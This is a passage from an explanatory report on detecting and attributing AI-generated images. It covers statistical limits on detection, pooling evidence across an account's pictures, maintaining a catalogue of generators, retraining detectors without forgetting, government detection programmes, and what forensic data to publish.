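Here TV is ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2, so the best possible accuracy is 60%. A detector reaches it by flagging every sunset, which catches 40% of the generated images but also wrongly flags 20% of the photographs. Such an overlap limits detection most when the threshold is strict. If the detector may flag only 1% of the photographs, it can catch at most 2% of the generated images, because sunsets are only twice as common among generated images as among photographs.

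The formula assumes that the detector's designer knows both distributions exactly. Real detectors learn from samples, usually of older generators, so they can fail while the formula still allows high accuracy. A 50% score from a published detector on a new model is therefore weak evidence about TV. A high score from a retrained detector is more informative because its accuracy sets a minimum for TV in that test, although part of the distance may come from differences in file preparation.

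The opposing view is that a picture can look real without being statistically identical to a photograph. Nobody would notice the small changes that the toy autoencoder described earlier makes to a picture. But a large image from its decoder consists entirely of equal pairs of pixels, and almost no photograph does. TV between its images and photographs is therefore close to 1, even if every picture is convincing. Training a generator to produce more plausible scenes would not remove this trace, because it comes from the decoder.

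Attribution results give a way to test current generators without using any photographs. On average, the classifier of Peng and colleagues separated pairs of leading 2026 models with 99.99% accuracy. For two generators A and B that a classifier can separate this well, the formula gives

TV(A, B) ≥ 2 × 0.9999 − 1 = 0.9998.

Total variation obeys the ordinary rule for distances that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. With R for real photographs,

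TV(A, R) + TV(R, B) ≥ TV(A, B).

At least one of the two generators must therefore be at a distance of about 0.5 or more from real photographs, and an ideal detector would be at least 75% accurate on its images. This holds whichever photographs R contains, but only for images in the same condition as those the classifier received.

Processing can reduce the TV distance between photographs and generated images. Halving the width of a photograph and its toy copy by averaging each pair of pixels makes the two identical and removes the decoder's trace. Applying the same compression or resizing to both kinds of image can never increase the TV distance, because a detector could always have applied that step itself. Photographs can also become more like generated images, for example when an editing tool passes the whole picture through an autoencoder. A generated image may therefore be easy to detect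 as an original file but impossible to detect after several rounds of sharing, whatever the generator's quality.

New designs have so far brought new traces, but no theorem guarantees that future designs will leave usable ones or that the traces will survive compression. Peng and colleagues' classifier could still recognise a version of HiDream-O1, which dropped the autoencoder, but that is only one case. A developer could also penalise detectable differences during a generator's training, as researchers have already done with the spectra of GANs.

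### Using many images from one source

Weak evidence from single images can add up when an analyst has many pictures from one source, such as a suspicious account. Suppose a detector is right 60% of the time, on generated and real images alike, and its mistakes on different pictures are unrelated. The analyst labels the account according to the majority of its pictures. With 25 pictures, at least 13 verdicts must be right, which has a probability of

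Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), for k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85.

C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 25. The table gives the chance of a correct majority for other numbers of pictures and for a weaker detector.

| Independent images | Detector right 60% of the time | Detector right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 5 | 68% | 59% |
| 25 | 85% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% |

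If a detector's advantage over guessing falls from 10 percentage points to 5, the analyst needs about four times as many images for the same reliability. As long as the total variation distance (TV) is above zero, the analyst can still identify the source with enough independent images, though the number may be impractically large.

A simple majority is the wrong rule for a detector whose error rates differ between real and generated images. The best detector in the example with three images flags 40% of generated images and 20% of photographs, so even an account that posts only generated images would usually have fewer than half of them flagged. A limit between the two rates works better. If 8 or more flags in 25 pictures count as a positive result, the test catches about 85% of fully generated accounts and wrongly flags about 11% of genuine ones. RINE in late 2025, with estimated rates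 of 39% and 31%, would need roughly 150 independent pictures per account to catch 85% of generated accounts while wrongly flagging about 15% of genuine ones.

Pictures from one account are seldom independent. They may share a camera, a filter, a subject or the same compression, and a detector that misjudges one is then likely to misjudge the rest. If the errors on any two pictures have a correlation of ρ, then n pictures are worth only about

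n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 25 pictures are worth about 4.3, and the chance that the majority is right falls from 85% to roughly two in three. Even a thousand pictures would be worth fewer than five. Near-duplicates are the extreme case, because ten crops of one image add almost nothing to the first.

An office can estimate this effect by running its detector on accounts whose pictures it knows to be genuine, and on sets of images it generated with similar prompts. If the detector flags most of the pictures from a few genuine accounts and almost none from the others, the errors are strongly related. The analyst should choose the pictures at random or use all of them, because picking the most suspicious ones makes any account look worse.

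After judging an account as a whole, an analyst still has to examine each picture separately, because many accounts mix photographs with generated images. An account may, for example, post mostly generated landscapes but one real photograph of a bombed building.

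## Keeping the catalogue current as new generators appear

Retraining on a few hundred images from each new generator can restore much of an old detector's accuracy, but someone first has to notice the generator. Hosted services can also change without a new version number, leaving the catalogue describing a model that is no longer available. To catch both problems, an office gives every entry the same fields, including a date for the next check and an expiry date.

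### What an entry contains

The generator and all the numbers in this example are invented.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Generator and version | Generator Q 2.1 |
| Dates | Released 14 September 2026; samples collected 16–18 September |
| Access route | Provider's API, standard quality, PNG files; the service always rewrites prompts |
| Related models | Version 2.0, already in the catalogue; decoder unpublished |
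| Sample set | 1,300 generated images, 1,000 photographs, matched and degraded copies; folder and file hashes |
| Visible errors | Unreadable small signs in 31 of 100 street scenes, and in 6 of 100 photographs |
| Visual habits | Backgrounds 11 levels brighter than other generators' average for the same prompts |
| Spectral traces | Peaks at multiples of 1/8 in original files; none after halving the size |
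| Learned traces | Attribution network right for 231 of 300 test images; 58 of the 69 errors named version 2.0 |
| Detection, original files | Flagged 270 of 300 generated images and 3 of 300 photographs |
| Detection after compression | Flagged 255 of 300 at JPEG quality 75 and 216 at quality 50; photographs: 4 and 7 |
| Confidence | High for detection in original files; low for telling version 2.1 from 2.0 |
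| Last check | 1 December 2026: detector flagged 88 of 100 new images |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or the day a new version appears |

The access route matters because the same model can deliver different files through a website and an API. For example, OpenAI leaves its watermark off some images that developers make through its API. A colleague can use the field for related models to see how specific an attribution can be. In this example, they could safely attribute an image to "version 2.0 or 2.1", but not to "version 2.1" alone.

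Counts are more useful than percentages because they show how much evidence there is. Catching 270 of 300 images and catching 9 of 10 are both 90%, but a detector that catches only 70% of images in the long run would still catch at least 9 in a sample of 10 about one time in seven.

Each finding needs its own confidence level, since an office can be sure about a generator's spectrum but unsure about its tendency to favour certain colours. A sensible rule is to record high confidence only after a second person has repeated the measurement on images set aside for testing.

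A catalogue entry's expiry date depends on how easily the generator can change. Three months is reasonable for a hosted service and a year for an open model, whose downloaded file stays the same. An expired entry may still be correct, but analysts shouldn't quote its error rates in a public finding until someone has repeated the tests.

### The monitoring cycle

Once a week, someone checks providers' release notes, model-sharing sites and public leaderboards for new generators. To catch unannounced updates, the office also sends each hosted service the same 100 prompts every month, with the same settings, and runs its detector on the results. Open models don't need this test, because an unchanged file hash shows that the model is the same.

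A more sensitive test for silent updates compares old and new images. The analyst reruns all 300 test prompts, trains a classifier to separate the stored images from the new ones using half of the prompts, and tests it on the 300 images from the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier would get 171 or more of those images right by chance only about 1% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the service has changed. The analyst then saves both sets in the same file format and repeats the test, in case the provider changed only its compression.

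New generators also show up in incoming material before anyone in the office has heard of them. When the attribution network cannot attribute images, staff can still use its summary numbers to group them. Ten similar images from three unconnected accounts would justify a closer look, although accounts that share a filter can produce such a group too.

This method misses images that the detector classifies as photographs, because they never reach the attribution network. An unflagged file with an intact C2PA record or a watermark from a generator's provider is a likely miss, which the office can find without extra labelling. The office should count these files every month and look at some of the pictures, since the provider's tool may have made only a small edit. For generators that add no marks, the office can inspect a random sample of unflagged images.

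When a new source appears, the analyst can open a provisional entry with about ten images, enough to suggest a likely source but not a version. The full sampling plan follows as soon as the office has access to the generator.

Old entries need retesting whenever the office changes its detector, because each rate applies only to one detector and one generator. A catalogue of 50 entries, each with 300 generated test images and 300 photographs in four conditions, would have 120,000 files to retest. Even at 2.21 images per second, the speed of the runner-up in the NTIRE competition, this would take about 15 hours on one processor.

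When a provider closes a service, the office stops the monthly runs but keeps the samples and leaves the generator in the attribution network, because its old pictures will keep circulating. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it indefinitely.

### An alarm rule and its errors

A detector that catches 90% of a service's images will rarely catch exactly 90 out of 100. An alarm rule has to allow for this variation without ignoring a real decline. One possible rule is to raise the alarm if the detector misses 18 or more of the 100 monthly images. If q is the true share of images it misses, the chance of an alarm is

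P(alarm) = Σ C(100, k) q^k (1 − q)^(100−k), for k from 18 to 100.

| True share of images caught | Chance of an alarm in one monthly check |
|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 1% |
| 85% | 24% |
| 80% | 73% |
| 70% | Over 99% |

An office that follows 20 services makes 240 checks a year, so it should expect two or three false alarms. It will usually notice a fall to 80% within two months, but noticing a fall to 85% takes about four months on average.

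The office can confirm each alarm by generating 100 more images on the same day and acting only if the detector again misses at least 18. This reduces false alarms to one in 10,000 checks, but it also lowers the chance of catching a fall in the detection rate to 80% in a given month, from 73% to 53%. The second test is worthwhile if acting means retraining the detector, but not if it only means that an analyst spends an hour looking at pictures.

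The rule also depends on the original 90%, which is an estimate from a test on 300 images. If the true rate was always 87%, which is quite possible with a test of that size, each check has about a 9% chance of a false alarm instead of 1%.

In *Generalizable and Adaptive Continual Learning Framework for AI-generated Image Detection*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule and retrained their detector whenever its accuracy on a new generator fell below 90%. Their test sets contain at least 900 images each, so chance has little effect on the measured accuracy. With only 100 images, a detector whose true accuracy is 92% would score below 90% almost one time in five.

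### Retraining without forgetting

A detector that trains only on images from the newest generator tends to get worse on older ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Wang and colleagues estimate the damage from the change in the network's weights θ:

F ≈ ½ (θ_new − θ_old)ᵀ H (θ_new − θ_old).

F is the increase in the loss on the older images, and H describes how sharply that loss curves around the old weights. By this estimate, moving the weights half as far causes a quarter of the forgetting. A penalty during training can also discourage moving the weights in the directions where the loss on the older images rises fastest.

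The team's framework does both. After training on the new images, it averages the old and new weights:

θ = ((T − 1)/T) θ_old + (1/T) θ_new,

where T is the number of sources learned so far. For the fifth source, the detector moves only a fifth of the way to its new weights. The framework also trains on flipped, shifted and otherwise altered copies of the new images, and replays a fixed set of 500 older ones. One drawback follows from the formula. By the fiftieth source the detector would move only 2% of the way, so an office that used this method for years would probably have to change the weighting.

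The test covered 27 generative models released between October 2017 and August 2024. The detector started with one GAN and was then tested on the other 26 in chronological order. Its accuracy fell below 90% on only 13 of them, and each of those triggered retraining with 100 to 1,000 images. After learning Stable Diffusion 3, for example, the detector needed no retraining for FLUX.1. This supports the view that a detector trained on one member of a family can recognise the others, but both sets of images came from the same collection, so shared file preparation may have helped.

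The table gives average accuracy (%) on all the sources learned up to that point:

| Way of updating | Just before Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Just after it | After the last source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images only | 74.3 | 51.9 | 73.9 |
| New images and simple replay | 83.7 | 84.5 | 90.7 |
| The team's framework | 96.2 | 87.4 | 92.3 |
| Full retraining on everything | 98.4 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

Replay alone recovers most of what the detector would otherwise forget by the end of the sequence, although it performs far worse than the framework for much of the sequence. The framework's sharp drop at Stable Diffusion 2.1 probably has as much to do with the file format as with the generator. The earlier images were PNGs, and those from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were the first JPEGs. The researchers think several other detectors failed on the same images because of JPEG compression. An office that gets a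 sudden alarm should therefore check the file format before it blames a new model.

*DECODE* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause of forgetting. After an update, a detector's features may still separate an old generator's images from photographs, but the boundary between "real" and "generated" has moved. Suppose that before an update, photographs scored below 0.3 and an old generator's images above 0.7, with a threshold of 0.5. After the update, photographs score below 0.1 and the old generator's images between 0.3 and 0.45. The two groups are still separate, but the detector now misses all the old generator's images. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fix this.

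DECODE deals with the two causes separately. For each new generator it trains a LoRA adapter, the small addition to an encoder's weights described earlier, under a rule that discourages the adapter from relying on a few dominant directions or reusing those of earlier adapters. It then merges the adapter into the encoder. Next it recalculates the final layer from a small store of 50 real and 50 generated images per generator:

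W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY.

X contains the stored images' features, Y their labels, and W the new weights of the final layer. The term λI keeps these weights from becoming too large. Solving for W takes one calculation instead of many training steps. The program chooses λ by leaving out each stored image in turn and measuring how well weights fitted to the others predict its label.

The researchers taught the detector eight generators in sequence, including Stable Diffusion 3, Imagen 3, a face-swapping program and an autoregressive model. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the generators learned so far:

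| Version | After four generators | After eight |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters | 69.5 | 96.9 |
| With the rule for varied directions | 91.6 | 99.1 |
| With the recalculated final layer | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| With both | 98.1 | 99.4 |

The problem doesn't show in the last column, because even ordinary adapters had recovered by the end, but an office has to rely on its detector in every month in between. With both parts in place, accuracy on earlier generators ended an average of only 0.39 percentage points below its best. A version that stores no old images finished at 99.14% accuracy, with an average loss of 0.70 points.

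The full version averaged 95.36% on 11 generators outside the training sequence. The rule for varied directions accounted for almost all of this, reaching 95.15% without the recalculated layer. The abstract's "19 generative domains" are these 11 plus the eight in the training sequence, and the 99.36% figure applies only to those eight. For four of the newest generators, including FLUX.2 and GPT Image 1.5, Cai and colleagues took the real photographs from COCO, a separate collection, so differences in size or compression between the real and generated images could have helped the detector.

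Other methods keep a separate module for each generator, so learning a new generator doesn't change the old modules. The program then has to choose or combine modules for each picture, and the number of modules grows with the catalogue. Two such methods, DevFD and SAIDO, scored 85.0% and 93.8% at the end of the same sequence.

Most research on continual learning deals with cases where the old training images are no longer available or reusing them all would take too much computation. An office with a well-kept catalogue still has them, and full retraining was the most accurate option in the larger test. It makes sense to retrain on everything a few times a year and refit only the final layer in between.

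### What governments and defence bodies are doing

The US military agency DARPA ran the largest public programme in this field. Its Media Forensics programme began in 2016 and Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) in 2020. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), SemaFor ended in September 2024 and the agency has since been passing its tools to the US government and industry. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that the company Aptima won a contract to commercialise the tools.

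SemaFor also left behind a public catalogue of analysis tools, not generators. DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* gives each tool's purpose and media type, and in many cases a licence and a contact. One tool for faces returns the closest picture to a suspect image that StyleGAN2 can produce, so an analyst can compare the two. The entry for an attribution tool includes a warning that its training data predates StyleGAN3 and diffusion models. Another tool uses the compression settings of the pictures in a news article to attribute the article to one of 30 websites.

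DARPA planned to add tools to the table as they matured, but the table is marked as last updated on 19 March 2024. It also lists a detector of generated text as a tool for images. Expiry dates and regular reviews would have shown readers which descriptions to trust.

SemaFor's open competition, AI FORCE, has continued since DARPA handed it over in March 2025 to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. Entrants build models that separate fully generated images from authentic ones. The authentic images include photographs that someone has edited without AI, which makes the competition a useful test of false alarms.

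In December 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the US military, awarded Hive a two-year contract worth $2.4 million, as Biometric Update's *DoD awards contract for deepfake detection to Hive* reports. The initial term ends around now. According to Hive, its models run offline on the customer's own computers and support the intelligence community. Running offline protects secret images, but someone has to bring in each new version of the detector. Hive's public detector produced the false alarm about Netanyahu's café video, so buyers have good reason to run their own tests.

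PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025) announced that they were among the winners of a challenge held by the same unit and Japan's defence ministry. Their joint system combines deepfake detection with software that tracks how narratives spread. Winning the challenge doesn't show that anyone bought the system or how accurate it is.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates such tools without buying them. In October 2026 it listed two challenges as running, one on text and one on image watermarks, and a challenge on generating and detecting images as "coming soon". NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) reviews technical approaches to content transparency but does not test particular products.

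In February 2026, the UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* announced a common framework for evaluating detectors, with Microsoft among the partners. The framework is meant to cover all types of detection tools and real threats such as fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. The government plans to use it to set expectations for industry. The government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, published before results were available, names the Home Office, the tax authority and the Alan Turing Institute among those involved.

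The Home Office also funded a challenge in January 2026 that combined benchmark tests with a live event, according to CREST, a British security research centre. More than 350 people took part over four days, including teams from Interpol and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They had to distinguish real, fake and partly manipulated material, which is closer to casework than choosing between wholly real and wholly generated pictures. The technology ministry commissioned a market study, DSIT (2026), of the supply of detection tools and the demand for them in Britain.

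European projects have concentrated on tools for journalists. EBU's *veraAI Tutorial 5* (2025) introduces a detector from the Greek institute ITI-CERTH and the University of Naples that estimates how likely it is that an image was generated. In 2026 another EU-funded project, AI4TRUST, was building a platform to find signs of disinformation and help professionals verify content, according to Digital Watch's *EU turns to AI tools to strengthen defences against disinformation*.

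The EU's diplomatic service keeps records of campaigns rather than generators. According to EUvsDisinfo's summary, EEAS (2026) recorded 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation in a year, with generated text, synthetic audio and manipulated video now in routine use. Linking such incident records to groups of images from unknown generators would help both the analysts who track campaigns and those who track generators.

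In France, PEReN (2024), a state office of digital experts, set up a public code repository for detecting generated images. In a talk summary published by the research network GdR IASIS, Raphaël Couronné of PEReN proposes a shared benchmark, because open-source detectors may not be both accurate and consistent in real use. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces asks companies entering its challenge on fake images to describe how they will keep up with new generators. Every buyer should ask suppliers the same question and write a deadline for updates into the contract.

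None of these bodies appears to publish a maintained catalogue of individual generators and their traces. An office can use their benchmarks as an independent check on its detector, but it still has to do the monthly work itself or share it with others.

### What to publish and what to hold back

Publishing entries lets outsiders correct them and saves small newsrooms from repeating the same work. It also makes accusations easier to check. If an office says a picture came from a certain generator but keeps all its evidence secret, nobody else can find any mistake.

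The main argument against publishing the catalogue is that it helps people who want to avoid detection. Developers have already trained generators to hide known spectral traces, and adding one generator's fine texture to another's image can mislead an attribution network. But anyone can run an open generator and measure its spectrum, so keeping those measurements secret protects very little. A detector's weights and exact thresholds are more sensitive, because someone who has them can keep altering a picture in private until it passes.

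Test images also lose much of their value once they are public, because developers can train on them. NIST dealt with this in its 2025 image pilot by having generator teams submit their images to it before detector teams could use them, and a leaderboard showed the scores. The organisers of an earlier British challenge built a collection of two million files, according to Identity Week. An office could not easily make a set that large by itself.

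A division by field is better than a single rule for the whole catalogue:

| Part of the entry | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version, dates, access route, related models | Everyone | Little use to an attacker |
| Visible errors and visual habits | Everyone | People need them to check a public finding |
| Spectra and error rates | Everyone | Others can repeat the measurements and compare detectors |
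| Training images | Everyone, where licences allow | Outsiders can test new methods |
| Held-out test images | A trusted evaluator | Publication would spoil the test |
| Detector weights and exact thresholds | Vetted partners | An attacker could practise against them |
| Groups of images from a live investigation | Partners on that case | Publication could warn the people behind them |

Publishing a list of visible errors can help a careful forger remove them before posting. It is still worthwhile, because such a forger would probably look for them anyway, and fact-checkers have to be able to explain their findings.

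### Early access to new generators

An office usually has no samples from a new generator on the day of its release. Generating them may take only hours, but retraining and testing the detector take longer, and the first convincing fakes may circulate in the meantime. Providers could help avoid this delay by giving defenders access a week or two before release.

Providers have reasonable objections to giving defenders early access to their models. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and early users might leak or misuse it before its safeguards are ready. The final version may also differ from the one defenders tested. Someone would have to decide who counts as a defender, and a small group of approved organisations could gain an advantage over everyone else. Providers that watermark their images may feel they have done enough.

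Most of these concerns are weaker if the provider shares images instead of the model. Defenders send a fixed list of prompts, the provider returns perhaps 1,000 unselected files exactly as the service would deliver them, and a neutral body such as a standards institute distributes them under an embargo. Leaked images might still reveal how good the model is, but not how it works. On release day, each office can run the test for silent updates to check whether the public version matches the early samples.

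Meta's own checker missed more than half of the pictures from Meta's generator after they were cropped, which makes the argument that watermarks are enough less convincing. Providers have been willing to make internal tools public, though. EBU reports that Meta used its detection systems only in-house until it released a public scanner in the summer of 2026.

Early samples would still cover only the providers that agree to take part, and these are likely to be the ones that already mark their images. Nobody can arrange advance access to fine-tuned models that anonymous users upload to sharing sites. For those models, an office depends on its weekly search and on the unknown images in its own incoming material.
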